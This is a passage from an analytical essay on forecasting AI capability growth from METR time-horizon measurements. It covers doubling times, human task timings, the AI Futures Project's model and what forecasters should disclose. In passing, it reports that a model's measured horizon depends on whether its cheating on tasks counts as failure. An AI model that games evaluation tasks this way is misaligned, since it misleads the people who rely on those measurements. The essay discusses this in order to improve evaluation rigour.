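| GPT-2 (2019) | 196 days | 224 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 116 days | 153 days | 6 months | 19 months |

On the longer record, the doubling time increases by only 14%, but the forecast date still moves 20 months later. The starting value is 1.6 doublings lower, and each remaining doubling takes longer.

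Tom Cunningham's warning about the long tasks, most of which have no human timings, therefore concerns the errors that matter most. The HCAST contributor described one way they could arise. METR probably underestimates the lengths of the tasks it has timed, which tend to be easier, because it drops failed attempts. If it also overestimates the lengths of the untimed tasks, which tend to be harder, growth will look faster than it is. Removing the estimated lengths made little difference at the time, but the best models then had horizons of under an hour and may have failed nearly all of those tasks. Models now succeed on many of them, so the early test is weak evidence about current measurements.

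Other errors could make growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the hard tasks would look shorter than they should, and AI horizons would be growing faster than measured. Witkin cites METR's finding that people spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions. This inflates the measured length of short tasks most, so correcting it would also make measured growth faster. But Witkin also expects specialists to save the most time on long tasks, which would mean that true growth is slower. Nobody has measured the net effect.

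The available reanalyses support METR's claim about the slope. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *Think Fast* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate set of questions that models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The horizons were noisy, but the doubling time changed little when the analysis left out any one model or benchmark, or kept only questions with real human times. The doubling time is still imprecise. It was 319 days when longer, multi-step tasks were included, with an interval from 155 to 612 days.

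These tests also mostly use tasks that had already been collected. When METR revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a bigger change than any that ErnestScribbler found.

METR's first premise has weakened. When month-long tasks were eight doublings away, an error in the slope mattered more than an error in the latest horizon. From a horizon of 40 hours, they are about two doublings away. A 10% error in a 3.6-month doubling time now moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by about three weeks, while changing the starting value by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves it by more than four months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a forecaster cannot determine from any estimate of the long-run slope whether month-long tasks were still more than a year away or had already arrived.

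In the replies to the HCAST contributor, a METR researcher ranked the team's confidence in its claims. The team was most confident that some kind of exponential trend existed on its tasks, less confident in the exact doubling time, less still in the exact horizons, and least confident in how far these results applied to real software work. A forecast of when AI will do a company's programming depends on all four claims.

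### How the AI Futures Project answers criticism

The AI Futures Project faces a harder version of the same problem because its forecasts add many assumptions to METR's data. It publishes its code, pays people who find errors and lets readers change the model's parameters on its website. Titotal could find the faulty speed-up formula only because the code was public.

Paying people to report errors works best for mistakes that both sides recognise once someone points them out. It can't settle the largest disagreements, which concern judgements such as whether successive doublings get easier. Adjustable parameters help more, because a reader who disagrees can enter another value and see how the forecast date changes. But the model has 33 of them, and a reader who doesn't know which ones matter will probably keep the defaults.

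Lifland has also published a dated list of his median forecasts for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with reasons for each change. The median was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In April, two versions of the *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because the model might contain mistakes or leave out something important. In July, he cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The list does not show how much each reason contributed, so readers can't tell whether his April allowance for mistakes had already covered some of the corrections.

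The AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the move towards earlier dates but thought forecasters should have made much of that change months before, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their pace of development. Zvi also disagreed with the project about the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027, which he put at under 50%. Readers can check such complaints against a dated record of what forecasters believed before the new evidence appeared.

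More broadly, the forecasters argue that a flawed model is better than unaided intuition. People have to plan for AI in any case, and someone who guesses a date also makes assumptions about growth but doesn't write them down.

Critics reply that most people see the date and never look at the code, so an assumption that largely determines the date should appear in the headline. The clearest example is the parameter that sets how quickly doublings get easier. It can move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder by about two decades, but a lead researcher at METR warned in January that there is little data on its value.

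Both arguments are sound, and a forecaster can satisfy both. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, the headline could have been that the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if doublings keep getting easier and in 2034 if they do not. This is only slightly longer than giving a single date, and readers can see from it which question to investigate.

Marcus made a similar complaint about METR's publicity in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praised most of the technical report for carefully describing its scope and gaps, but argued that METR's blog and social-media posts left out those qualifications.

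### What to publish with a starting value

A horizon should appear in the same sentence as the rule that produced it. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) comes close by mentioning the scoring rules in its headline, but it gives the horizons and the rules themselves only in the text. If several rules are defensible, the forecaster should give a date for each and explain any preference. Averaging the horizons is misleading. The geometric mean of 11.3 and 270 hours is about 55 hours, which none of METR's rules produced. A forecaster who needs one distribution can assign each rule a probability and run simulations under all of them.

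*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) advises treating horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark, because they depend on the choice of human times, the type of task and the mix of attempts. A useful report would therefore state how many people attempted each task, how experienced they were, how they were paid, how many failed, and which task lengths are estimates. It would give these figures separately for short and long tasks, because errors that differ between the two distort the growth rate.

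Readers also need to see where the fitted curve misses the data. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics in METR's November update. METR also publishes the analysis code and raw data for its horizons, which helps outsiders test objections. ErnestScribbler still had to ask for more data to find out whether more skilled people had worked on harder tasks.

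In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter standard for evaluations that support safety claims. They want regulators to make AI developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit them to outside experts. These include the assumptions that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, that evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities, and that forecasts of future models are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart note that a good track record could support the last assumption but that none existed. They argue that if a developer cannot justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests.

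Under this standard, METR could still report how Sol performed on its suite, but a company could not cite a time horizon of 11.3 hours as evidence of safety without defending the decision to count cheating as failure. The company would also have to disclose who supplied the supporting evidence and who could have blocked publication.

A headline has no room for every assumption. One workable rule is to include any assumption that would move the result outside the published interval if replaced with a reasonable alternative. For Sol, the treatment of cheating belongs in the headline because the alternatives give 71 and 270 hours, both above the interval's upper limit of 40 hours. For Opus 4.6, giving all models a common slope lowers the horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes, which is within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, so that choice can go in an appendix. Switching from software tasks to visual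 computer use would divide the horizon by at least 40, so the headline has to specify software tasks.

The rule fails when the interval is so wide that it includes almost every estimate. Lifland's date for 90% confidence in the Automated Coder was 2085, which is consistent with nearly any assumption about growth. In such cases the forecaster should name the assumption that changes the median most and give the median date with and without it.
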